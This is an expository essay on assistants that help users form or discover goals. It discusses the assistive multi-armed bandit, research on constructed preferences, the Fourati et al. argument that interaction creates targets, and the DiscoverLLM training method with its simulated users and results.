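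Another reply is that people have a range of preferences rather than a single one. In a *random utility* model, the value someone places on an option varies between occasions, and the system estimates the whole distribution of values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this describes many constructed preferences well. The model corrects the assumption that all inconsistency is error.

They argue, however, that a random utility model can't distinguish a varying preference from no attitude at all, or from variation caused by wording or order, which a system shouldn't learn as part of what the person values. Estimating the distribution also requires repeated choices in varied contexts, which a dataset with one judgement per pair doesn't contain.

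Finally, the assistant can give old choices less weight. In one version of Baker and colleagues' model, the agent may switch goals after any action, with probability γ. If γ is zero, the goal never changes and early actions count as much as recent ones. If γ is close to 1, only the latest actions matter. The goal-switching version matched people's ratings of the dots best in two of the three experiments.

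In the essay example, suppose there is a 25% chance before each new choice that the user's goal is redrawn at random from the two tones. After three intimate choices, the assistant now assigns the intimate tone a probability of 94% rather than 98.5%. After two intimate choices and then a distant one, that probability is 52%, so the assistant can recover from an early mistake.

Forgetting suits people who change their minds, but it represents the change as a jump from one complete goal to another. When users only add to their goals, it also discounts requirements they still hold. Adding to a goal may be more common than changing it. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of 75 conversations between people and writing assistants.

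### Helping someone who is still learning

The repaired assistant can detect that a user is undecided, but it doesn't model how reading drafts helps them decide. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which the person learns what they like by trying things.

A *multi-armed bandit* is an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown average rate. To earn as much as possible, the player has to balance trying new arms against returning to those that have paid well. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm and a robot decides which one to pull. The human sees the reward, but the robot sees only what the human suggests. For the essay writer, each arm would be a tone, each pull a draft in that tone, and the reward how much the writer liked the draft.

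Helping someone who already knows the best arm is easy. If they suggest it more often than any other, even with some mistakes, the robot can pull whichever arm they have suggested most. The expected total loss compared with always pulling the best arm (the *regret*) then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Helping a learner is harder because someone has to use pulls to find out which arm is best. In an ordinary bandit, no strategy can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

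Chan and colleagues proved that the easy strategy can fail permanently with a learner. For example, suppose a human always suggests the arm with the best results so far. One arm has a known value, and a second is better on average but gives poor results at first. The human goes back to the known arm, the robot copies them, and neither tries the better arm again. An assistant could make the same mistake with an essay writer whose first intimate draft happened to be badly written.

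The robot can solve this by making the human try every arm from time to time, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulling the arm the human has suggested most often. As long as the human suggests the arm with the best average reward so far more often than any other, the share of pulls that go to worse arms shrinks towards zero.

In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, some simulated humans picked the arm with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise chose at random. A robot trained to help this kind of learner increased their total reward by about 2.1 points, while a robot that assumed they already knew the best arm reduced it by almost 4. For most of the learning strategies, help based on this mistaken assumption was worse than no help.

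Robots trained for other learning strategies also reduced these humans' reward, so it wasn't enough for a robot to allow for some kind of learning. Chan and colleagues therefore called for research into how people actually learn what they like.

Skilled learners weren't always the easiest to help. Under the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy, the human suggests the same arm after a reward and switches to another at random after a failure. Humans who use it do badly alone because they abandon good arms after one poor result. But each suggestion shows whether the last pull was rewarded, so a robot can in principle do as well as an optimal player who sees every reward. In the simulations, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across strategies, the more the human's early suggestions revealed about the best arm, the better the pair did. By analogy, a user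 who says plainly whether they liked the last draft may be easier to help than one who explores more cleverly but reveals less.

In another version, the robot chose in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human do so. Robots trained to help learners first let the human experience all the arms, then watched which ones the human chose, and finally kept pulling the one the human seemed to prefer. Robots trained on the assumption that the human already knew the best arm skipped the first stage. For an AI helping with an essay, the first stage would mean showing the user several tones before treating any choice as evidence of what they want.

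The learners in all these simulations were simple programs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to risk-averse people, in a version where the rewards are observable.

Chan and colleagues note that preferences change with experience, but their model represents this as learning about rewards that stay the same. At the start of each game, every arm gets a random payout rate, and pulling an arm reveals something about its rate without changing it. In the essay version, each tone would have a fixed average worth to the writer before they read any drafts. Simon's organism, which doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it eats some, fits this model if that liking was already settled. The model doesn't fit a writer who comes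 to value restraint because they have just read a draft that had none. The worth of each tone then depends on which drafts came before, so there may be no fixed best arm for the robot to find.

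## Whether the goal was there all along

The learners in Chan and colleagues' simulations discover rewards that were fixed from the start. People who work with a generative system may or may not be doing the same. The essay writer may have wanted a revealing but restrained essay all along and discovered this through the drafts, or the drafts may have helped create the wish.

The first view supports an argument for automation:

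1. Before seeing any output, the user has a standard that would sort possible outputs into better and worse ones.
2. Seeing outputs gives the user and the system information about this standard but doesn't change it.
3. A system that knew enough about the user could work out the standard without showing them anything.

If all three premises are true, better inference could eventually replace the interaction. Fourati and colleagues defend the second view with an argument of their own:

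1. In some tasks, the user's standard leaves important questions open until the user has reacted to some outputs.
2. The standard that the user then forms depends partly on which outputs they saw.
3. Predicting this standard doesn't make the user hold it.

They conclude that these tasks will need human participation however capable AI becomes.

Both arguments go from whether the goal existed beforehand to whether a system could do without the user, but these are separate questions. A goal can exist and still be impossible to infer in advance, and a new goal can be easy to predict. In Chan and colleagues' game, the best arm exists from the start, but someone has to pull the arms to find it. The business students had no settled price in mind for the keyboard, but their social security numbers influenced their offers, so anyone who knew the numbers could have guessed who would offer more.

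### Revealing, refining and constituting a target

Fourati and colleagues say that interaction *reveals* a target when it makes an existing standard clear enough for the person and the system to work with. A researcher who knows what a paper contributes but struggles to put it well may find the right wording by comparing drafts, while the contribution stays the same. Fourati and colleagues also include standards that a human colleague would have understood without explanation. The newsletter writer's cousin, for example, would know that every piece has to be jokey.

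Interaction *refines* a target when it makes a broad standard more specific without changing its direction. A researcher who starts out wanting a persuasive paper may come to want one that is clear, rigorous and accessible.

Interaction with generative AI creates a goal when it forms, reorganises or replaces the standard by which the user judges the output. For example, a designer who wanted a minimalist look may decide, after seeing some alternatives, that accessibility matters more.

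Their main example is a user who asks for an image of a modern coffee shop. Asking for a brighter image changes the image, and asking for rough versions from several camera angles changes the procedure, but neither changes the user's goal. After looking at the images, though, the user may realise that they want a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead, and then even an excellent picture of a modern coffee shop is no longer what they want. It can be hard to tell at the time which kind of change a request makes. Someone who keeps asking for a "more human" image seems to be making small corrections, but may turn out to have been moving towards a different standard.

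The case of the researcher who finds the right wording is consistent with the view that users have hidden preferences, and Fourati and colleagues agree that hidden preferences explain some cases like this. The case of the persuasive paper is harder to classify. Rigour was already part of the researcher's standard if they would have rejected a persuasive but sloppy paper on the first day, and it is new if they would have accepted one. The word "persuasive" fits both possibilities, so we would need the researcher's judgments of actual papers to decide between them.

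Fourati and colleagues reply that the hidden-preference reading is weaker for refined and constituted targets, because in those cases the standard starts out incomplete or changes altogether. This follows from their definitions, but it doesn't show that any real case fits them, and the designer is an invented example. An opponent could say that the designer always cared more about accessibility and hadn't noticed that minimalist designs lacked it.

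They also write their view as a rule:

next target = Φ(history so far)

The history contains every earlier target and output, what the user and the system did, how the user judged the results, and influences that nobody observed, such as a lapse of attention. The function Φ turns this history into the next target. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person's reward stays fixed. Under Φ, two people who want the same thing now may want different things after the next draft because their histories differ.

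The rule allows for such changes but can't be evidence that they happen, because Φ may return the old target unchanged. Fourati and colleagues also count revealing a target as a change, so the target in the rule can change when the user only finds better words for a wish they already had.

### Older versions of the dispute

Economists have had a similar argument about choices between bets. Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to make the preference reversals disappear, proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024) that Plott believed each person has coherent preferences, which their decisions don't always reveal. In his view, unfamiliar tasks bring out biases, but with enough experience and incentive, people make considered choices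 that reflect their underlying preferences. If this is right, the essay writer's early drafts are practice in finding out what they already wanted.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott assumed people were rational underneath even when they didn't behave that way, and used psychology only to explain the failures. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explains illusions but takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same cue also helps them judge distances correctly. By the same reasoning, a writer's first and last judgments of a tone probably come from the same kind of process, and coming last doesn't make a judgment the true preference.

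Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis in a series of experiments and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice even after repeated experience with real incentives, sometimes in a market. This is evidence against the hypothesis for bets, but it may not apply to something like an essay about one's own life, which most people care about more than a bet.

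The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that some well-known experiments had exaggerated how far people construct their preferences, because the experiments used unusual tasks that favoured the effect. In Simonson's view, people also have *inherent preferences*, which are stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them, and these matter most when people experience a thing directly. If so, reading a draft should bring out these preferences better than answering a question about tone.

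Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agreed with much of this but chose to speak of dispositions that underlie preferences. They discuss the Nintendo Wii, a games console whose remote control responds to the player's movements. People who had never seen such a remote may well have been disposed to enjoy lifelike games, but Kivetz and colleagues distinguish this from already preferring a motion-sensitive remote. They conceded that researchers can't easily test whether a particular choice came from an inherent preference or a constructed one.

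They also describe a formula, by Amos Tversky and Simonson, that makes room for both:

value of an option in a set = its value in any setting + weight × effect of the other options

If the weight is zero, only the lasting preference counts. A larger weight could explain why a candid essay seems better beside an evasive one than it does alone. But the term for the lasting preference stays the same however many drafts the writer reads, and forming a new goal would mean changing that term.

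*Preference construction and preference stability*, another 2008 reply to Simonson, argues that a lasting preference need not be inherent, because people can construct preferences and then keep them.

Bernard Roy, who worked on methods for helping organisations make decisions, argued in *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993) that the models in this field can scarcely claim to describe a reality independent of the observer and the other people involved. He thought an adviser should help people construct "keys" that let them move forward in line with their objectives and values, rather than search for an existing answer. This is mainly a view about what advisers should try to do, and it could be good advice even if hidden preferences exist. Roy also assumes that people already have some objectives and values.

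### If a disposition counts as a goal

Under Ram and colleagues' definition, a user with an unformed goal is already disposed to accept some options and reject others. Someone who thinks users have hidden preferences can argue that this disposition is the goal.

Whether the goal was there all along then depends largely on whether the user's disposition to accept or reject drafts stays the same whatever they have seen before. Suppose the essay writer would accept a restrained draft and reject an effusive one at any point in the process. Then there is a fixed set of acceptable essays, even if the writer can't describe it, and an intent-inference model's guesses about that set can be correct. The writer's goal for the tone would be unformed only in the sense that they don't yet know their own standard. Asking them about tone would still fail, and showing them drafts would still help. Kim and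 colleagues train their assistant on simulated users of this kind, who have goals from the start that they can't yet state.

Now suppose the writer would come to want restraint after reading an effusive draft, but warmth after reading a stiff one. The writer has this disposition before seeing any drafts, but it could produce either goal. A system that knew the disposition perfectly could predict which goal each sequence of drafts would produce, but couldn't tell from this which sequence to show. Even if we call the disposition a hidden goal, the system can no longer use it as a target, and whoever chooses the order of the drafts influences which goal the writer forms.

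The answer can also differ between broad and specific goals. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The essay writer, who may have respected their family's privacy for decades, has wanted restraint in this essay for only an hour. The train designer may also have long disliked filth, but that dislike would amount to a hidden goal of replacing the toilets only if it had been bound to lead him there. With a different first idea, he might have planned bins that are easier to clean instead.

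### Predicting where the user will end up

Fourati and colleagues also consider an opponent who accepts that targets change but imagines a system that predicts what the user will eventually want and delivers it immediately.

They reply that small errors add up over a long interaction. In their example, a target has two possible values and switches between them with probability ε in each round. The chance of predicting it correctly in all T rounds is at most (1 − ε)^T, or about 35% for ten rounds when ε is 0.1.

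But the user wants a picture, so the system only needs to predict the last target. That is also hard in this illustration, where the best guess is right about 55% of the time because the target keeps switching. If many routes led to the café, though, a system could get every route wrong and still deliver the right picture. The switches also have nothing to do with the drafts, so the illustration describes someone who would change their mind just as often without seeing any drafts.

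Fourati and colleagues add that some people never settle on a target, so there is no final target to predict. But most users have to stop somewhere, and a system could try to predict where.

In one reply, Fourati and colleagues return to the coffee shop example. Suppose the system correctly predicts that the user will end up wanting the neighbourhood café and shows it straight away. The user may reject it because they haven't made the comparisons that would have made it attractive. The researchers conclude that the predicted target depends on the process that the system skipped.

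At least three kinds of user would reject the picture of the café. The first wants a modern coffee shop at this point, a target that the interaction would later replace. The second has no view about the style yet and might reject the first modern picture too. The third would have preferred the café all along but would recognise this only after seeing it next to other pictures, as Plott would expect of a beginner. All three react in the same way, so the rejection can't show that no target existed.

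### Supplying the argument as well

The opponent can also suppose that the system explains why the café is better. Fourati and colleagues answer that if the explanation changes what the user values, it has the same effect as the longer interaction. The process then still happens, but in a single exchange.

The claim that the goal was there all along is more convincing for some explanations than for others. Suppose a user is opening a coffee shop on a residential street, and the system points out that many customers will be retired neighbours who stay for hours. If the user chooses a cosy design for this reason, they are applying a standard they already had, that the place should suit its customers, to a fact they had overlooked. Now suppose the system instead writes a paragraph that makes cosiness sound delightful, but could have made sleekness sound just as delightful. If either paragraph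 would have won the user over, the system's choice between them determined what the user wanted.

We could judge the café example the same way. If good arguments can persuade the user to want the café but not a 1950s diner, something about the user already favoured the café. If equally good arguments can persuade them to want either, they weren't just slow to recognise what they wanted.

The reply also considerably weakens the conclusion that Fourati and colleagues want to establish, which is that human participation will persist. Reading one paragraph and saying yes would count as participation, and a company hoping to automate design work could accept that much.

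### Does the order of the drafts matter?

Fourati and colleagues suggest that users who start with similar goals may end up with different ones if they see different outputs while working with the AI. If the goal existed beforehand, the outputs should affect how long users take to find it, but not what they find.

In *Path dependent preferences*, Hoeffler, Ariely and West (2006) ran four studies of how early experiences shape new preferences. People whose first experiences were good searched less, encountered a narrower range of options and developed their preferences less. This fits the researchers' prediction that people tend to stay near where they happened to start. But the same thing could happen if everyone had fixed tastes, because people who stop looking never find out what they would have liked better, as with some of Chan and colleagues' simulated humans.

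A better test would show people the alternatives they had missed. Half of a group of essay writers could read effusive drafts first, and the other half stiff ones. After settling on a tone, everyone would choose between a restrained essay and a warm one, both written by other people so that nobody was defending their own work. If 60% of each half chose the restrained essay, the order of the drafts would have affected only how people arrived at their preference. If 80% of one half and 40% of the other chose it, the order would have influenced the preference itself.

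Kahneman described an informal version of such a test in an email to Sugden. People said whether they would replace a lost ticket, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same value in cash. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes when they considered the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first said yes and kept that answer, so both groups tended to end with the same answer.

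Another pair of questions described the same outcomes, once as lives saved and once as lives lost. People who noticed they had given conflicting answers were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed more truly theirs. If these observations are right, one person can have an underlying answer to one question and none to another.

### Does the new preference last?

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as working in a cubicle, from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. One came with a private office and an 18-minute commute, but very little holiday and a salary $600 below average. The other had better pay and holidays, but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute.

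Right after choosing, the students' ratings of the features had shifted in favour of the job they picked. A week later, the ratings had roughly returned to their starting level. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices, and the ratings returned to their starting level within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers.

The students' choices also matched their initial leanings, which grew stronger during the decision. This favours the hidden-preference side, because the students seem to have already had a slight preference and exaggerated it long enough to decide.

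One result fits less well. After choosing, the students in the first experiment gave less weight to the aspects in which their chosen job was worse. The average weight fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.8 a week later.

The students also had nothing at stake, and before the final ratings the researchers told them that both offers were no longer available. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when the features are new to people or when people keep returning to the decision, as someone who publishes an essay about their father might do for years. Hoeffler and Ariely similarly found in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people's tastes in a new area settle as they make choices. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which choosing changed people's preferences most often when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain. They also cite brain-imaging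 studies that found lasting changes after difficult choices.

A preference that lasts a week may have existed before the interaction or formed during it, since either kind should last. If the preference fades, the interaction may have produced only a temporary enthusiasm. Simon and colleagues suggest that this is why some things that looked attractive in the shop end up unused in the wardrobe. A writer could similarly lose interest in a tone that appealed to them during the interaction.

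### Would people accept the end point if they saw it first?

The rejected café is a thought experiment, and Fourati and colleagues report no data on it. The closest evidence is that most of the professionals who tried EvalGen recognised its suggested criteria as what they wanted, though they may have adopted some of those criteria only when they saw them.

A person can go through the process for the first time only once, so an experiment would have to compare groups. Researchers could ask 100 people to develop an image of a coffee shop and note the most popular final style, say the neighbourhood café. Another 200 people with the same brief would rate images in that style straight away. Half would then look at images of various other coffee shops while the other half did a puzzle, and all 200 would rate the original images again.

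If the 200 people liked the café as much at first sight as the 100 did at the end, most people didn't need the interaction. If ratings rose as much after the puzzle as after the images of other coffee shops, people probably just needed time to get used to the idea. If ratings rose only after the images of other coffee shops, comparison matters, but it might have either revealed a preference or created one.

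The researchers could separate these explanations by varying the images. Suppose one set led people to favour the café and another led similar people to favour a diner. If both groups had seen good examples of each style and still disagreed a week later, someone who thinks the goal was there all along would have to say that many of these people had two hidden goals, and that the images determined which one they expressed.

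## Training assistants to help users form a goal

An assistant could help the essay writer whether the drafts revealed a goal or created one. DiscoverLLM, a training method that Kim and colleagues released in February 2026, teaches language models to help people who can't yet say what they want.

Training requires a score for each reply, which should be higher if the reply has brought the user closer to knowing what they want. Developers can't observe this in real people, so Kim and colleagues built a user simulator whose goal they could inspect. At first, the simulated user can't put most of this goal into words.

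### A user who can't yet ask for a cat

The simulator stores a goal as a set of trees. Each tree covers one aspect of the output, such as its subject or its tone, and runs from a broad requirement to more specific ones. For example, the tree for a poem's subject might go from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" to "includes a cat".

Each requirement is in one of three states, which control what the simulated user can write. If a requirement is *discovered*, the user can ask for it outright ("I want it to be about a cat, not a dog"). If it is *emerging*, the user can only hint ("maybe a smaller, more domestic animal?"). If it is *undiscovered*, the user can complain that something about the subject feels wrong, but can't suggest a direction.

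After each reply from the assistant, a language model goes down the tree to check which requirements the reply has addressed. It considers a specific requirement only if the reply has addressed the broader one above it. A draft that meets a requirement, or a question that names it, counts as *direct engagement*, and the requirement is immediately marked as discovered. For example, "Would you like it to be about a cat?" would count, but "What kind of pet?" is too general.

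Near misses count as *tangential engagement*. A poem about a dog doesn't include a cat, but reading it may help someone realise that they want a cat in the poem. The simulator gives each requirement a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss adds 0.25 to a total. Once the total exceeds the threshold, the requirement moves up one state and the total resets. A low threshold represents a preference that the user recognises easily.

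### Working backwards from a finished piece

The trees come from existing stories, news articles and drawings. A language model lists the specific requirements that a piece satisfies, then makes them more general, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet". Finally, it arranges all the versions into trees and writes a short opening request that mentions only a few of the broadest requirements.

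The average piece yielded about 27 requirements in five or six trees. To check the trees, Kim and colleagues asked 38 people to judge 314 pairs, each with a requirement and one below it that was meant to be more specific. The judges found that the two requirements dealt with the same aspect of the piece in 86% of the pairs. In 85% of those, they judged the lower requirement to be more specific.

This method produces a plausible set of requirements, but it can't recover how the original writer arrived at them. Someone who wrote a story about a cat may have started with the cat and never thought about pets in general.

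### One conversation, scored turn by turn

Each reply earns a reward:

reward = number of newly discovered requirements − length penalty

The penalty discourages long replies. For most of the training, it was 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250, up to a maximum of 1.

In the poem example, suppose the thresholds are 0.4 for "pet" and 0.6 for "cat". The user asks for a poem with an animal in it, so "animal" is discovered from the start. The assistant writes 200 tokens about a heron. This counts as one near miss for "pet" and contributes 0.25, which is below the threshold. The reward is 0, and the user says the animal doesn't feel right. The assistant then asks what kind of animal the user would like. The user doesn't know, and the reward is 0 again.

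Next, the assistant offers three openings, about a fox, an owl and a whale, in 450 tokens. These three near misses bring the total for "pet" to 1, so that requirement's status changes to "emerging". But the reward gives credit only for discovered requirements, so this reply scores −0.2, the penalty for its length. The user can now hint at a more domestic animal.

The assistant responds with a 200-token poem about a dog. "Pet" is now discovered, which earns a reward of 1, and the dog counts as a near miss for "cat". The user likes having a pet in the poem but wonders about a different one. Finally, the assistant offers verses about a hamster, a parrot and a cat in 350 tokens. The cat verse matches, so "cat" is discovered and the reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

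The three openings helped the user get from herons to pets, but they earned the lowest reward in the conversation because the reward covers only a single turn. CollabLLM instead scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation goes.

The example also shows why the reward favours offering options. Only one option has to match, and the others can lower the reward only by making the response longer. If the assistant had used 450 tokens on the fourth turn to offer a dog, a rabbit and a cat, it would have uncovered both "pet" and "cat" and earned 1.8.

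### Results with simulated users

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had two OpenAI models reply to the simulated user on every turn. GPT-4o mini had no special instructions, while GPT-4.1 had detailed instructions to explore several directions when the user's wishes were unclear and to build one thing when they were clear. The reply with the higher reward became part of the conversation. A five-turn conversation cost about 19 cents, including building the trees.

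They used these conversations to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate the winning replies. The second was *direct preference optimisation*, in which it learns to make the winning reply more probable relative to the losing one. For Qwen, they added a third stage in which the model wrote its own replies and learned from the rewards those replies received.

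The table gives discovery scores for tests on 100 new pieces per task. The score is the share of requirements that the simulated user discovered within five turns, with half credit for emerging ones. It leaves out requirements that all or none of the assistants uncovered, so a score of 45 doesn't mean the user discovered 45% of the whole goal.

| Assistant | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
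|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama with a prompt | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM (based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama with DiscoverLLM, two stages | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with a prompt | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with DiscoverLLM, three stages | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

DiscoverLLM raised the scores in most cases, by up to 10 points over the untrained model. It did not help Llama with technical writing. Kim and colleagues explain that news articles share conventions that a draft has to get right first, but the trained model offered variations on those conventions too.

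More discovery didn't always lead to a better final piece. After the five turns, each assistant wrote a complete version, and another model checked it against the most specific requirements. In creative writing, the Llama model with the best discovery score got 28.4 on this check, slightly below the untrained model's 30.0. The fully trained Qwen model got 33.7, compared with 30.4 for the untrained one.

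The trained models also did well in tests designed by other researchers. In CollabLLM's test, where the simulated user has a complete article in mind, the Llama version of DiscoverLLM produced text closer to the article than CollabLLM did. So learning to help undecided users did not make it worse at helping users who knew what they wanted but hadn't said all of it. A small safety check found no clear increase in harmful replies. Such an increase had been a concern because a model that explores vague requests might also explore dangerous ones.

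### When offering options goes too far

Kim and colleagues also studied how the Qwen models behaved in creative writing. They had a language model label each turn as *convergent* if it mainly developed a single output, or *divergent* if it offered several options or asked several questions. They then examined every run of three consecutive turns.

In 91% of these runs, the untrained model was convergent throughout. It kept revising the same draft, even when the user's complaints were too vague to guide a revision. In one conversation about a corporate fugitive who is secretly the chief executive, the user was unsure about the setting and the technology, and the untrained model changed minor details. DiscoverLLM offered three different versions, which led the user to realise that they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

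Supervised fine-tuning overcorrected. After this stage alone, 43% of the runs were divergent throughout, and the discovery score was 34.9, no better than the untrained model's 35.2. Constant branching keeps the user from developing any one option far enough to discover specific requirements, many of which come up only after a draft has settled the broader ones. The later training stages produced a more even mixture and the best scores.

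A language model judge still gave the overcorrected model 90 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 36 for the untrained model. The judge was told to reward asking questions and exploring possibilities, so the score measures whether an assistant behaves like a collaborator, which is a poor guide to whether it helps.

### Why the prompt backfired

The experiments also tested prompting a model to help users discover what they want, as an alternative to training. The prompt helped Qwen with creative writing but made Llama worse at all three tasks. Qwen responded by offering concrete options, while Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer.

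The prompt was part of the problem. It told the model to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear and gave "Could you provide more details" as an example. It also recommended multiple-choice answers and specific suggestions, but only to save the user effort. These instructions work well for the newsletter writer but badly for the essay writer.

A better test would have given a small model the detailed instructions that GPT-4.1 followed while producing the training data. Those instructions said that users often don't know what they want until they see options, and described when to explore and when to build. The published comparison doesn't include this test, so we can't tell how much of DiscoverLLM's advantage a better prompt could have achieved without training.

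The simulator's rules also make general questions look useless. A real person asked "What kind of animal?" might realise that they want a pet, but the simulated user never does.

### A study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people online to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants: the untrained Qwen model, the same model with the prompt, or a version of DiscoverLLM with two stages of training. Participants chose a topic from a list and exchanged at least eight rounds of messages with the assistant. Unlike the participants in CollabLLM's study, they did not answer planning questions first, so more of them probably began with unformed goals.

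84% of people who used DiscoverLLM rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If each group had 25 people, these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so DiscoverLLM led the untrained model by one person. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 17 points in favour of the untrained model to 25 points in favour of DiscoverLLM. Reliably detecting a real difference of 4 points would take roughly 1,400 people in each group.

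DiscoverLLM's users were also more satisfied with their writing, spent less time on it, and gave higher ratings early in the conversation. These results make a benefit more plausible, but they come from the same small groups, so a few easily pleased participants could have affected several of the results.

Users' comments fit the analysis of the models' behaviour. They said the untrained model followed commands but "repeated things" and made only minor changes. The prompted model gave some people ideas, but others felt it "wasted time" before starting. Some DiscoverLLM users praised its suggestions, and one said it "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found the options overwhelming or "a bit standardised", and one complained that the model deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

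Of the other two assistants, the simulator ranked the prompted Qwen model above the untrained one for creative writing, but fewer participants gave the prompted model a high rating than the untrained one. That difference is only about two people, so it may be chance, but the study doesn't confirm that the simulator ranks assistants as real users would.

### What the simulator assumes about people

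In the simulator, goals only become more specific. Once the simulated user discovers they want a pet, they never go back to wanting a wild animal. To check whether this was realistic, Kim and colleagues looked for reversals in the 75 conversations with real people and found them in only four. One person, for example, asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme.

Four reversals is probably an undercount. A language model first flagged likely reversals and the researchers checked only those, so they would have missed any the model overlooked. People can also change their minds without saying so. More importantly, the task took about 15 minutes on average and produced a short piece of writing that most participants had little reason to care about. If 5.3% of people reversed a preference in every 15 minutes of work, about 42% would do so at least once in two and a half hours, the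 time Dorst and Cross gave their industrial designers. The rate could rise or fall as a project goes on, but a low rate in short tasks doesn't mean reversals are rare in long ones.

Kim and colleagues argue that allowing reversals would only make the task harder, but it could also change which behaviour works best. An assistant trained on users who never change their minds has no reason to check whether an early requirement still matters, or to keep an abandoned draft in case the user returns to it.

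A second assumption is that users are already disposed towards everything they will eventually want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery rather than construction. Suppose a real user reads the heron poem and decides they want to write about herons. This can't happen in the simulator, where the heron only moves the user closer to a pet. An assistant therefore gets no credit for a good idea that wasn't in the finished piece on which the tree is based, even if a real user would have been just as happy with it.

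The simulated user also becomes aware of an undiscovered requirement as soon as a draft satisfies it. Real people can miss things, as some of Schön's architects did.

Finally, the simulated user can discover what they want only through the assistant's replies, never by writing a prompt, talking to a friend or going for a walk. Yet some people in Chen and colleagues' study worked out part of what they wanted while writing a prompt. Ignoring such discoveries exaggerates how much users depend on the assistant and gives the assistant no reason to ask a question that might get someone thinking.

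### From simulated users to real ones

DiscoverLLM's simulated user is a language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) instructed to play a person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of role-play prepares an assistant for real people. They trained copies of one small model with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulated user was a language model playing a role, and another was trained to imitate real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

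In one study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two anonymous assistants and chose the better reply on every turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained model, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the imitation of real users won 58%. In a separate automated test, the gap between the two trained assistants was widest in creative writing. Using larger models to play the role did not help.

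Models that play users tend to be cooperative and predictable, so an assistant trained with them may learn habits that work only with them. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this by forcing their simulated user to be vague and by basing rewards on the tree instead of a judge's overall impression. The failure that Suh and colleagues found may therefore not fully apply to DiscoverLLM, but it still makes good scores with a simulated user weak evidence that real users would benefit.

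Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with models from OpenAI and Anthropic playing the user, and DiscoverLLM still had the best discovery scores. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of Gemini. But all the versions used the same kind of tree, so the results all depend on the assumption that goals work this way.

Simulated users can also react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied objected 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model objected 27.1% of the time in both cases, mainly because it responded to whether the assistant was correct. Three other simulators were close to real users in this respect, so developers need to check each simulator.

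Language models are also poor at guessing people's tastes. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences between designs with simulated ones and found that the models failed systematically with all six methods tested. DiscoverLLM partly avoids this problem by taking its requirements from finished pieces instead of having a model invent a taste. The model still determines which near misses count and how the requirements fit together.

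### Other simulated users that change

Several benchmarks from 2026 let a user's requests change during a conversation but fix the final goal in advance. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gives coding assistants a vague description of a program and lets them question a simulated user, whose answers come from a hidden list. The paper considers writing vague requirements from scratch but raises the concern that the task would then have no definite answer. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the requirements arrive one after another, but the complete set is the same as when the user states everything at the start.

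In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) go further by including changes of mind. They start with a problem with a known answer and invent a conversation that leads up to it. A simulated user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change this to Brooklyn, and then ask the assistant to book a table. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 solved 99% of a set of school maths problems when it received each one in full, but 80.5% when each emerged through six such changes. On a set of real software bugs, its score fell from 86% to 80%.

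Changing a detail did little harm by itself. GPT 5.5 still solved 97% of the maths problems after two revisions with no other changes. Switching to a related task did more harm, reducing the score to 87.5%. Strong models can thus follow a clearly stated change of mind quite well, so reversals may be less of a problem for them than for an assistant that loses track of such changes.

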